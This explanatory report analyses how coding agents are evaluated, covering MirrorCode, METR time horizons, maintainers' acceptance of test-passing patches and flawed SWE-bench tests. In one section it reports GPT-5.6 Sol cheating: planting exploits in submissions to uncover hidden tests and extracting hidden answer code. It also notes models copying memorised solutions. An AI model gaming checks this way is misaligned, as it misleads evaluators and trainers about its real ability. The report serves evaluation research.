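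Agents have done surprisingly well on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that has both advantages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The existing program, its documentation and some example tests act as a precise specification. The new program must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, Epoch AI hides 34% of these tests from the agent so that it can't pass by storing a list of the expected outputs.

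One of the 25 target programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an unaided engineer would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so even these versions don't count as complete solutions.

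An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's main suite. It also rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, according to a preliminary Epoch AI report quoted in the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*. Even the low end of the human estimate for gotree, two weeks of full-time work, is about 80 hours, well beyond that horizon. The comparison is loose because the human time is an estimate and a single success doesn't establish a 50% success rate. At first, models still couldn't rebuild larger programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* gives Claude Opus 4.7 the top score of 56% and reports that every model failed on the most complex tasks.

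METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's main suite, and allows that both may be true. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. The first reason concerns the agent's success signal, and the second concerns the trainer's. MirrorCode can't separate them, because a task that is easy for an agent to check is also easy for a developer to turn into training. By October 2026, researchers were building training environments for this kind of work, as in *ProgramGym* (2026). That is too late to explain the earlier results, but it shows that program reproduction is suitable for training.

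Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the target programs are mostly open source and models have probably seen much of the original code. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation, and failed on some they appeared to have memorised. It concluded that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed.

The same pattern appears outside MirrorCode. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify. Its examples are rebuilding programs, finding security vulnerabilities and making code faster. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. These two groups of tasks differ in many ways besides ease of verification, so the contrast suggests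 the training explanation but doesn't test it.

### A search for the responsible factor

In 2026, an analyst writing on LessWrong compared many tasks in METR's data to see whether one property accounted for most of the difference in agents' success. The analyst tested several ideas, including AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's proposal that agents do best on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas.

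The analyst put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have. The model read the instructions, explored the files and graded the task on about 25 factors, mostly with a yes or no. Several factors described the agent's success signal:

- whether the agent can check its exact score cheaply and without limit
- whether it can at least check a good approximation, for example by setting aside some data to test its solution on
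- whether it can reliably tell before submitting that its solution passes
- whether it gets diagnostic feedback, such as error messages, as well as a score

Other factors included whether the task resembled those in a model's training, whether known approaches were enough to solve it, and whether the agent could easily recover from mistakes.

The analyst then measured how much harder or easier each task was for AI than its length predicted, averaging over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The analyst correlated each factor with this difference, compared the average difference for tasks with and without the factor, and tested how well the factor predicted whether a task was harder or easier than expected. This last test left out tasks close to their predicted difficulty.

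Before running the full analysis, the analyst named three factors as the most promising. One was whether a task had an easy approximate check and needed no novel ideas. Another was whether an agent could solve the task by applying well-known methods or by using known methods to improve its score in small steps. All three factors had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected. In a wider set of factors, also chosen in advance, only whether known approaches were enough was significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of the three tests. Few factors were significant even without a correction for testing so many.

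The analyst calls this mostly a null result but still believes agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others. That is reasonable, because the study had little chance of detecting the effect of a missing success signal. Like the messiness regression, the study covers only tasks that a program can score, so it leaves out work with no agreed standard of success.

The grades are also uncertain. The analyst checked only some by hand and found certain definitions vague. GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions, which might have helped it judge how much original thinking a task needed. Yes-or-no grades also hide differences of degree, such as whether a check takes a second or an hour.

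Cheating may also have hidden a real effect. METR scores a run as zero if the agent cheats, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. If agents cheat more often when they have a scoring script to exploit, tasks that are easy to check will look harder than they are.

The null result doesn't contradict METR's messiness regression, which used older models, human raters and a total score. If several factors each matter a little and tend to occur together, their total can show a clear trend even though no single factor stands out. The analyst, who has read many transcripts, suspects that several overlapping factors are involved. Their best guess is that agents do well when a task is close to their training and when they can improve their score step by step. But tasks that allow step-by-step improvement are probably common in training, so this guess doesn't separate the value of feedback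 during the run from the value of practice beforehand.

### Passing the check without doing the work

A check can also mislead the agent, the trainer or the evaluator about whether the work has succeeded. Kwa and colleagues point out that a language model could meet a task's size and accuracy requirements and still be useless, for instance if it took a minute to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). This can happen without any cheating, because the check leaves out something the requester would consider obvious. Human reviewers find similar faults in code that passes its tests.

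Agents sometimes exploit the check deliberately. METR (2026) defines cheating on its task suite as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using forbidden strategies to improve the result, instead of solving the task as intended. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

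The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, even though both come from the same agent runs. This is direct evidence that measurements of an agent's ability can be distorted when it exploits the checks, while the evidence about missing feedback and training is mostly indirect.

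None of the treatments measures how often the model would have solved the tasks honestly, which is what METR wants to know. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

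METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Because METR's post drew on confidential information, OpenAI had to approve it before publication, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

An agent that searches for wrong answers the check will accept raises f, which the simple model of repeated tries treated as a fixed property of the check. If exploits raise f from 0.2 to 0.5, the proportion of accepted answers that are right falls from 68% to 46%, even though the agent passes just as often. During training, a scoring program with a loophole rewards the exploit as much as the honest solution, so the model may learn to look for loopholes. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the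 exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie in how evaluators set the task.

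## How much agent-written code that passes its tests would maintainers accept?

Even without cheating, an agent can write code that passes its tests but that nobody would want to use. Open-source software projects are a good place to measure how often this happens because their maintainers already decide whether code is good enough. When a contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, a maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for changes. Besides the outputs that tests check, the maintainer considers whether other people will be able to read the code and build on it.

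METR has twice compared whether agent-written code passes tests with whether it is good enough to merge. In a small 2025 study, METR staff found that none of an agent's submissions were ready to merge. In a larger 2026 study, maintainers rejected about 60% of the agent-written changes that had passed their tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the same projects had previously accepted.

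### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* describes how one agent did on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature). Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR chose only issues for which the developer had also written tests, starting with the shortest.

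The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. It received the text of the issue and a working copy of the project but never saw the developer's tests. On average, it passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the developer's solution on GitHub, which hosts both projects.

METR's staff then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of these runs, skipping three issues for lack of time. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault and counted a run's code as mergeable only if it had none.

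| Fault | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Key documentation missing or substandard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

None of the 15 was mergeable, and every one had at least three of the five faults. Runs that passed the tests were more likely to have working code, but they had the other four faults about as often as runs that failed. With so few runs, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

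The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, with each needing at least 15. The average is about a third of the time the developers had spent on an average issue. Across all 15 submissions, the average estimate was 42 minutes. METR calls these figures very rough because its staff estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without asking the original developers.

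### A function that worked

One passing submission shows what the tests missed. To resolve an issue, the agent had to write a function that takes a string of text, a start position and an end position, and returns the visible characters in between without breaking any of them. A family emoji looks like one character but consists of several joined together, so an ordinary slicing function can cut it in half. Given a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, with positions 1 and 2, the new function should return the pizza.

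The agent's function finds every boundary between visible characters, counts the characters, and cuts the string at the right two boundaries. It passed all 26 of the developer's test cases, which included empty strings, negative positions, skin-tone emoji, and Hindi and Chinese text. The reviewer considered it functionally identical to the human version.

The submission still had four of the five faults. The library already had a function for counting visible characters, but the agent wrote its own. It also added input type checks that the reviewer thought were redundant. The tests and documentation were inadequate, and there were formatting errors. The reviewer estimated that fixing all this would take 15 minutes. Users wouldn't notice the duplicate code, but in a library of this size, it gives maintainers more code to keep correct.

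Holistic review doesn't always show which code is correct either. For another issue, the agent had to write a function that runs a given operation on each item in a list. Its version returned the list afterwards and skipped any empty slots, while the human's version did neither. Neither the issue nor the tests covered these behaviours, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which version was right.

### How much 0 of 15 can prove

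If each submission has a probability q of being mergeable, the chance that none of the 15 is mergeable is (1 − q)^15. This chance stays above 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval, until q reaches about 22%. A result of 0 out of 15 is therefore compatible with a true rate from zero to about 22%. For the four submissions that passed their tests, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 60%. METR first published a chart with an interval of zero to zero and later acknowledged the mistake.

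So this study alone can't rule out that maintainers would accept more than half of the agent's test-passing work. It gives stronger evidence about particular faults. Fourteen of the 15 submissions lacked adequate tests, which would be very unlikely if this agent usually wrote adequate ones.

The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about an hour on METR's main suite, so a 38% pass rate under automated scoring is about what one would expect on issues averaging 1.3 hours. That average is based on developers who knew the projects, and outsiders would probably have needed longer. The agent's success rate fell to zero only when people applied a broader standard.

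That standard was high, though, because large projects with hundreds of contributors need strict rules about documentation, formatting and tests. METR notes that agents may do better where such rules matter less. A script that someone will run once and delete, for example, doesn't need documentation. The reviewers were also METR staff rather than maintainers. They knew an agent had written the code, and they didn't review any human submissions for comparison.

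### Maintainers review the code themselves

METR (2026) addressed most of these weaknesses in its March study, which used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of changes. An automated grader then runs hidden tests. Some check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that it doesn't break anything that used to work.

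METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's issues, and agents pass the grader about as often on these issues as on the full set. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

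The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. The main sample was the 265 that had passed the grader. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good patches fail the grader. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one a maintainer would reject.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they would in real life, and didn't tell them which ones AI had written. The maintainers could sometimes have guessed, since AI models have recognisable habits and the human patches were already part of the projects. Each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, in separate batches, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

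The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that projects usually run on every pull request, because METR couldn't run them on old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests, and the maintainers had to judge the rest by reading. A maintainer who can't run the code might reject a patch out of caution or miss an error that the checks would have caught, so it isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the acceptance rate.

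METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This instruction helps the agents considerably, because inadequate tests were the most common fault among the passing submissions in the 2025 study.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree with one another, and their standards change. To measure this, METR gave them 47 golden patches, the original human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so an agent whose patches were as good as the human ones would also score about 68%.

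METR adjusts for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores don't change, because all golden patches pass the grader.

After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the grader, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR shows the underlying rates only model by model, but the two gaps are enough to work out the averages. If G is the average pass rate and M the average unadjusted acceptance rate, then

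G − M = 34.9

G − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 23% and G about 58%.

| Standard | Average share of agents' patches that meet it |
|---|---|
| Passes the automated grader | 58% |
| A maintainer accepts it | 23% |
| A maintainer accepts it, adjusted for strictness | 33% |

Maintainers thus accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the grader, or 58% after adjusting for noise. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after this adjustment, slightly more than the 42% implied by these averages. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which is consistent with the unadjusted rejection rate of about 60%.

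The 2025 result is compatible with this. If 40% of passing submissions are acceptable, a reviewer who looks at four of them will reject all four about one time in eight.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do accept bad patches, the adjusted figure of 33% is too high. If some maintainers approved the golden patches because they recognised them, the 68% is inflated and the adjusted figure is too low.

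The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80%. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty, so it understates how uncertain the gap's size is. Putting those two values into the equations still leaves an adjusted gap of between 16 and 29 points.

Many of the rejected patches needed more than a final polish. METR also asked the maintainers how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of golden patches met this looser standard. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, but after adjustment the agents' scores were still only about half of the grader's scores.

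The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter maintainer. With only four in total, the average could change noticeably if METR repeated the study with different reviewers.

METR also converted the results to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success was based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes when it was based on the maintainers' decisions. This drop is larger than the roughly 3.4-fold drop for three extra points of messiness. However, most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, and their lengths are estimated only in broad ranges, so METR had to extend its curves well beyond the data. METR is confident that the grader's results overstate the horizon by a lot, but not about the exact ratio. It has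 only weak evidence on whether the gap changes as models improve.

### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches that had passed the grader didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code in the project, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models on code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong.

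The gap between tests and maintainers therefore has two sources. Tests let some faulty code through, and maintainers also reject some code that works.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) examines the first source and describes two weaknesses in SWE-bench's tests. The tests may never run the code that the patch changed, or they may run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. The researchers wrote stronger tests to catch both problems. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about a fifth.

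That is less than the share METR's maintainers rejected, as we would expect if maintainers also reject working code. But the patches came from different agents, and stronger tests can be wrong too. The SWE-ABS researchers found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of their new tests depended on particular details of the golden patch. They revised or removed those tests before counting the rejected patches.

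The second source is harder to study, because it involves standards that projects often don't write down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives a clear example from a benchmark that open-source maintainers helped to build. The agent had to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints a warning to the error output, and use it for every warning in the project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line and sent the others directly to the error output.

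Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. This is enough to reject the patch under the benchmark's criteria. Cognition, which owns FrontierCode, makes coding agents and so has a commercial interest in how people measure them, but the fault is easy to understand without relying on Cognition's scores.

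Maintainers aren't perfect judges either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' pull requests meant to make software faster. Of the 30 that maintainers merged, nine either gave no significant improvement on the main workload or made it slower. Nearly half changed how the software behaves on inputs their tests didn't cover. METR's acceptance rates therefore measure whether code satisfies a maintainer, which is closer to real use than a test result but doesn't prove that the code is correct.

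### First drafts and vague instructions

METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually submits a first version, reads the maintainer's objections and revises it. The golden patches are final versions, so METR compared agents' first drafts with human work already revised in this way. An agent that could read the comment "we already have a function for this" might quickly fix the problem.

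METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. The agents had to fix an issue and pass hidden tests, and had little reason to think style mattered. The runs also used an older scaffold, from before a significant upgrade in February 2026 that is listed on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR guesses the older scaffold lowered the grader's scores and the maintainers' scores about equally, but it hasn't tested this.

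Some evidence suggests that instructions alone aren't enough. In the 2025 study, the prompt told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, yet 11 of the 15 submissions had formatting or typing errors. The prompt didn't mention documentation, so better instructions might have helped more there.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving agents a maintainer's requirement in writing and checking whether they followed it. The researchers took comments that maintainers had made on real pull requests, turned them into general requirements, and built 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. In one of the pull requests, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, had added a feature in a way that would have broken other people's programs, and the reviewer suggested a compatible design.

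Each task has one set of tests for the repair and another for the requirement. In one task, the software should raise an error when it gets a type of data it can't handle, and the requirement is that the error message names that type. A patch that raises the error without naming the type fixes the original problem but fails the second set of tests.

Across four models, 644 repairs passed the first set of tests, but 221 of them (about a third) failed the second. The agents were given the requirement, so unstated standards can't explain these failures.

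The one-third figure doesn't apply to ordinary pull requests, though. He and colleagues kept only tasks where an agent could fix the bug while violating the requirement, which makes such failures more likely. An AI model also inserted the bugs and wrote the tests. On the other hand, each task has only one such requirement, while a real maintainer may have a dozen.

None of these studies tested what happens when an agent gets a maintainer's comments and tries again. METR suggests measuring how long agents and humans take to produce a finished patch, including the rounds of review. The 24-point gap mainly represents extra work for reviewers if agents can fix most faults after one short comment, but a more serious weakness if they introduce new faults each time.

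### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic scoring can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by removing unfair problems from an older benchmark, but *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many remained. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

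The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that only one particular way of writing the solution can pass. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that aren't in the issue description. For example, the description of a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, covers one missing solution to a type of equation. The original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed only the one in the description, so they failed the tests.

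METR's 2025 study includes a milder case, in which an agent worked on an issue about adding support in Hypothesis for a new way of naming data types. Two of the tests also check that Hypothesis uses any custom settings users have registered for such a name. The issue doesn't mention custom settings, though a comment below it suggests handling the new names in much the same way as an existing feature. The agent ignored custom settings and failed both tests. METR counted this as a fault in core functionality, which is reasonable if a careful developer would have followed the hint.

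OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that a sample chosen this way shows how tests go wrong, but not how often across the whole benchmark. Still, if the engineers were right, at least about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. METR checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%).

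The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues where the grader had actually rejected an acceptable one. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, or be correct but too badly written to merge. METR's check was small, and METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random. Its result of one in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

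Based on the averages worked out earlier, about 42% of agents' patches failed the grader. If maintainers would accept some of those patches, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would rise, which could change the gap.

| Share of failing patches that maintainers would accept | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% (METR's assumption) | 24 points |
| 3.7% (METR's check) | 22 points |
| 19% (upper limit for that check) | 12 points |

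Some tests are unfair, so the benchmark misses some good work. But maintainers would have to accept about 39% of the failing patches to close the gap completely, and even that wouldn't change what they thought of the patches that passed.

OpenAI's audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the golden patch or exact details of the issue for certain problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an "edit_only" setting that the issue doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes.

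Memorisation could affect METR's comparison in either direction. If a model reproduces the whole golden patch, the patch should pass the grader every time and maintainers should accept it about two-thirds of the time, so both scores go up. If the model has memorised only a name that the tests require, the gain is mostly in its grader score.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

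Many of these tasks have overly strict tests or leave out requirements, as in the older benchmark. Others have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, also found both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro's tests. It had an AI model judge whether agents' patches solved the problems in 30 random tasks from the benchmark. VentureBeat reports that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve benefits if its competitor looks unreliable, and its AI judge may have made mistakes, but the results broadly agree with OpenAI's.

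The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by the time of OpenAI's audit. If 27 to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14% of the benchmark, even if it solved every sound task. It could have passed them by submitting incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, by guessing unstated requirements, or by already having the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark before the audit because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

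## Is the gap narrowing as models improve?

Agents are getting better at messy tasks and at writing code that maintainers accept. It is less clear whether the gap between their performance on this work and on clean, automatically graded work is narrowing. METR found similar trends on its messier and cleaner tasks, but also weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers rises more slowly than test scores. The best models of 2026 still break many of the requirements reviewers set.

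### A lower level or a slower trend

An agent may have a shorter time horizon on messy work but the same doubling time, so that it reaches each milestone a fixed period late. Or its horizon on messy work may also double more slowly, which matters much more. If h is the current horizon, H is the horizon someone is waiting for and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(H/h)

Halving h adds one doubling, so the milestone arrives D later. Doubling D doubles the whole wait.

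Kwa and colleagues use 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as a milestone. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, an agent needs about 6.5 doublings to get there. With their doubling time of 207 days, the waits are:

| Assumption | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Horizon and doubling time as measured | 3.7 years |
| Horizon half as long | 4.3 years |
| Horizon six times shorter | 5.2 years |
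| Doubling time twice as long | 7.4 years |

METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was roughly six times shorter when maintainers, rather than tests, judged its code. Even a gap that large would delay the milestone less than a doubling time twice as long on messy tasks. With the longer doubling time, the gap would also keep growing. When the horizon on clean tasks reached a month, the horizon on messy tasks would be only about 17 hours.

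Kwa and colleagues wrote that their forecast that agents will do days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if the horizons were off by a factor of 10, because that is only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years of progress. A constant gap also means a shorter delay when progress is faster. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, a sixfold gap is a delay of nine months instead of a year and a half.

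Most of the evidence on trends is in success rates, though, and a gap in percentage points can widen or narrow while the ratio between two horizons stays the same. Suppose an agent's horizon is always 3.4 times shorter on messier tasks, the factor estimated earlier for three extra points of messiness. On one-hour tasks, the gap in success would be 14 points when the agent's horizon on cleaner tasks is 15 minutes, 24 points when it is an hour, 23 points at four hours and 12 points at 16 hours. The gap is largest in the middle because weak agents fail most tasks of both kinds and strong agents pass most of them. The gap in points can therefore widen even if agents aren't improving more slowly on messy work, and narrow even if they haven't become better at handling mess.

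### Trends on METR's messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a messier and a less messy half. On tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, and they found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

Agents started out worse on messier tasks, so an equal gain in points probably means their horizons on those tasks grew at least as fast. On METR's curve, with the β of 0.86 used before, a 40-point gain from 30% to 70% requires a horizon about seven times longer, while the same gain from 10% to 50% requires one about 13 times longer. These starting points are illustrative, but any similar pair gives the same ordering.

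This is the best evidence for a constant gap, but it comes only from fairly clean, automatically scored tasks. Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they can't rule out meaningfully slower trends on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. They say the main sources of uncertainty in their forecast are whether their results apply to real-world work and whether the trend will change.

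The trend looked faster on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. But the researchers suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for the easiest tasks. That would make weaker models' horizons look too short and exaggerate the growth.

### Maintainers' decisions on five models

In METR's study of maintainers, the share of patches that maintainers accepted rose more slowly than the share that passed the grader's tests. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year after METR adjusted for strict reviewers, with a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to 20.

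METR calls this weak evidence, and the result depends heavily on one model, GPT-5, which was poor at code quality and did not have the top benchmark score when it came out. When METR kept only the four models that had the top score at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

The results also differ by project. Acceptance rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than test scores for Sphinx (standard error 7.6) and 23.7 points more slowly for pytest (10.5), but 12.1 points faster for scikit-learn (10.0). Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so most of the apparent slowdown comes from two people's views of five models.

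Even if the gap is really widening by 9.6 points a year, newer models aren't necessarily writing less acceptable code. Without the adjustment for strict reviewers, the gap widens by 15.5 points a year. Using the same method as for the averages in the previous section, these two figures imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted acceptance rate by about 18. On average, maintainers accepted 58% of passing patches after adjustment. If they had rejected the other 42% for every model, the gap would have widened by 0.42 × 28, or about 12 points a year, which is slightly more than the measured 9.6. The data are therefore consistent with agents passing more tests each year while maintainers reject a steady share of the passing patches.

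Converting the results to time horizons doesn't settle the question:

| Model, in order of release | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by the grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

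The ratio between the two horizons rises from 2 to about 20, then falls to 6. METR estimates that the grader's doubling time could be anywhere from 158 months shorter than the maintainers' to two months longer, an interval so wide that METR finds it "hard to take seriously."

The change in the reasons for rejection is more encouraging. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more mergeable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many that would once have failed the grader were now rejected only for poor code quality. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Counting accepted patches doesn't capture the earlier improvement, because a patch with one stylistic fault and a patch that does nothing useful both count as rejected.

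METR points out that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. Acceptance rates could then rise or fall without any change in what the agents produce, which would further complicate future comparisons.

### Are merge rates improving at all?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that METR's merge rates haven't risen since early 2025. The author compared three descriptions of the data: a steady upward slope, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. To test each one, the author left out one data point at a time, fitted the description to the rest, and scored it by how far its prediction was from the missing point, so lower scores are better.

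| Description | Brier score (squared error) |
|---|---|
| Steady slope | 0.0129 |
| One step | 0.0117 |
| Flat line | 0.0100 |

The flat line did best. The author concludes that language models have not improved at programming for over a year.

That is far more than five data points can support. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so the three descriptions predict almost equally well. The method also puts a sloped line at a disadvantage when there are so few points. Four of the five models came out between February and September 2025. When the 2024 model is left out, a line fitted to the other four must be extended back eight months to predict it, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The flat line also beat the step, although the author thinks there probably was a step. With so little data, the simplest description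 can predict best because it has the fewest values to estimate.

Entropic Thoughts is right on the narrower point that METR's data don't show a clear rise in merge rates during 2025, a year in which many people claimed large gains. According to a postscript, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the post's argument doesn't extend to 2026.

### Newer models and reviewers' requirements

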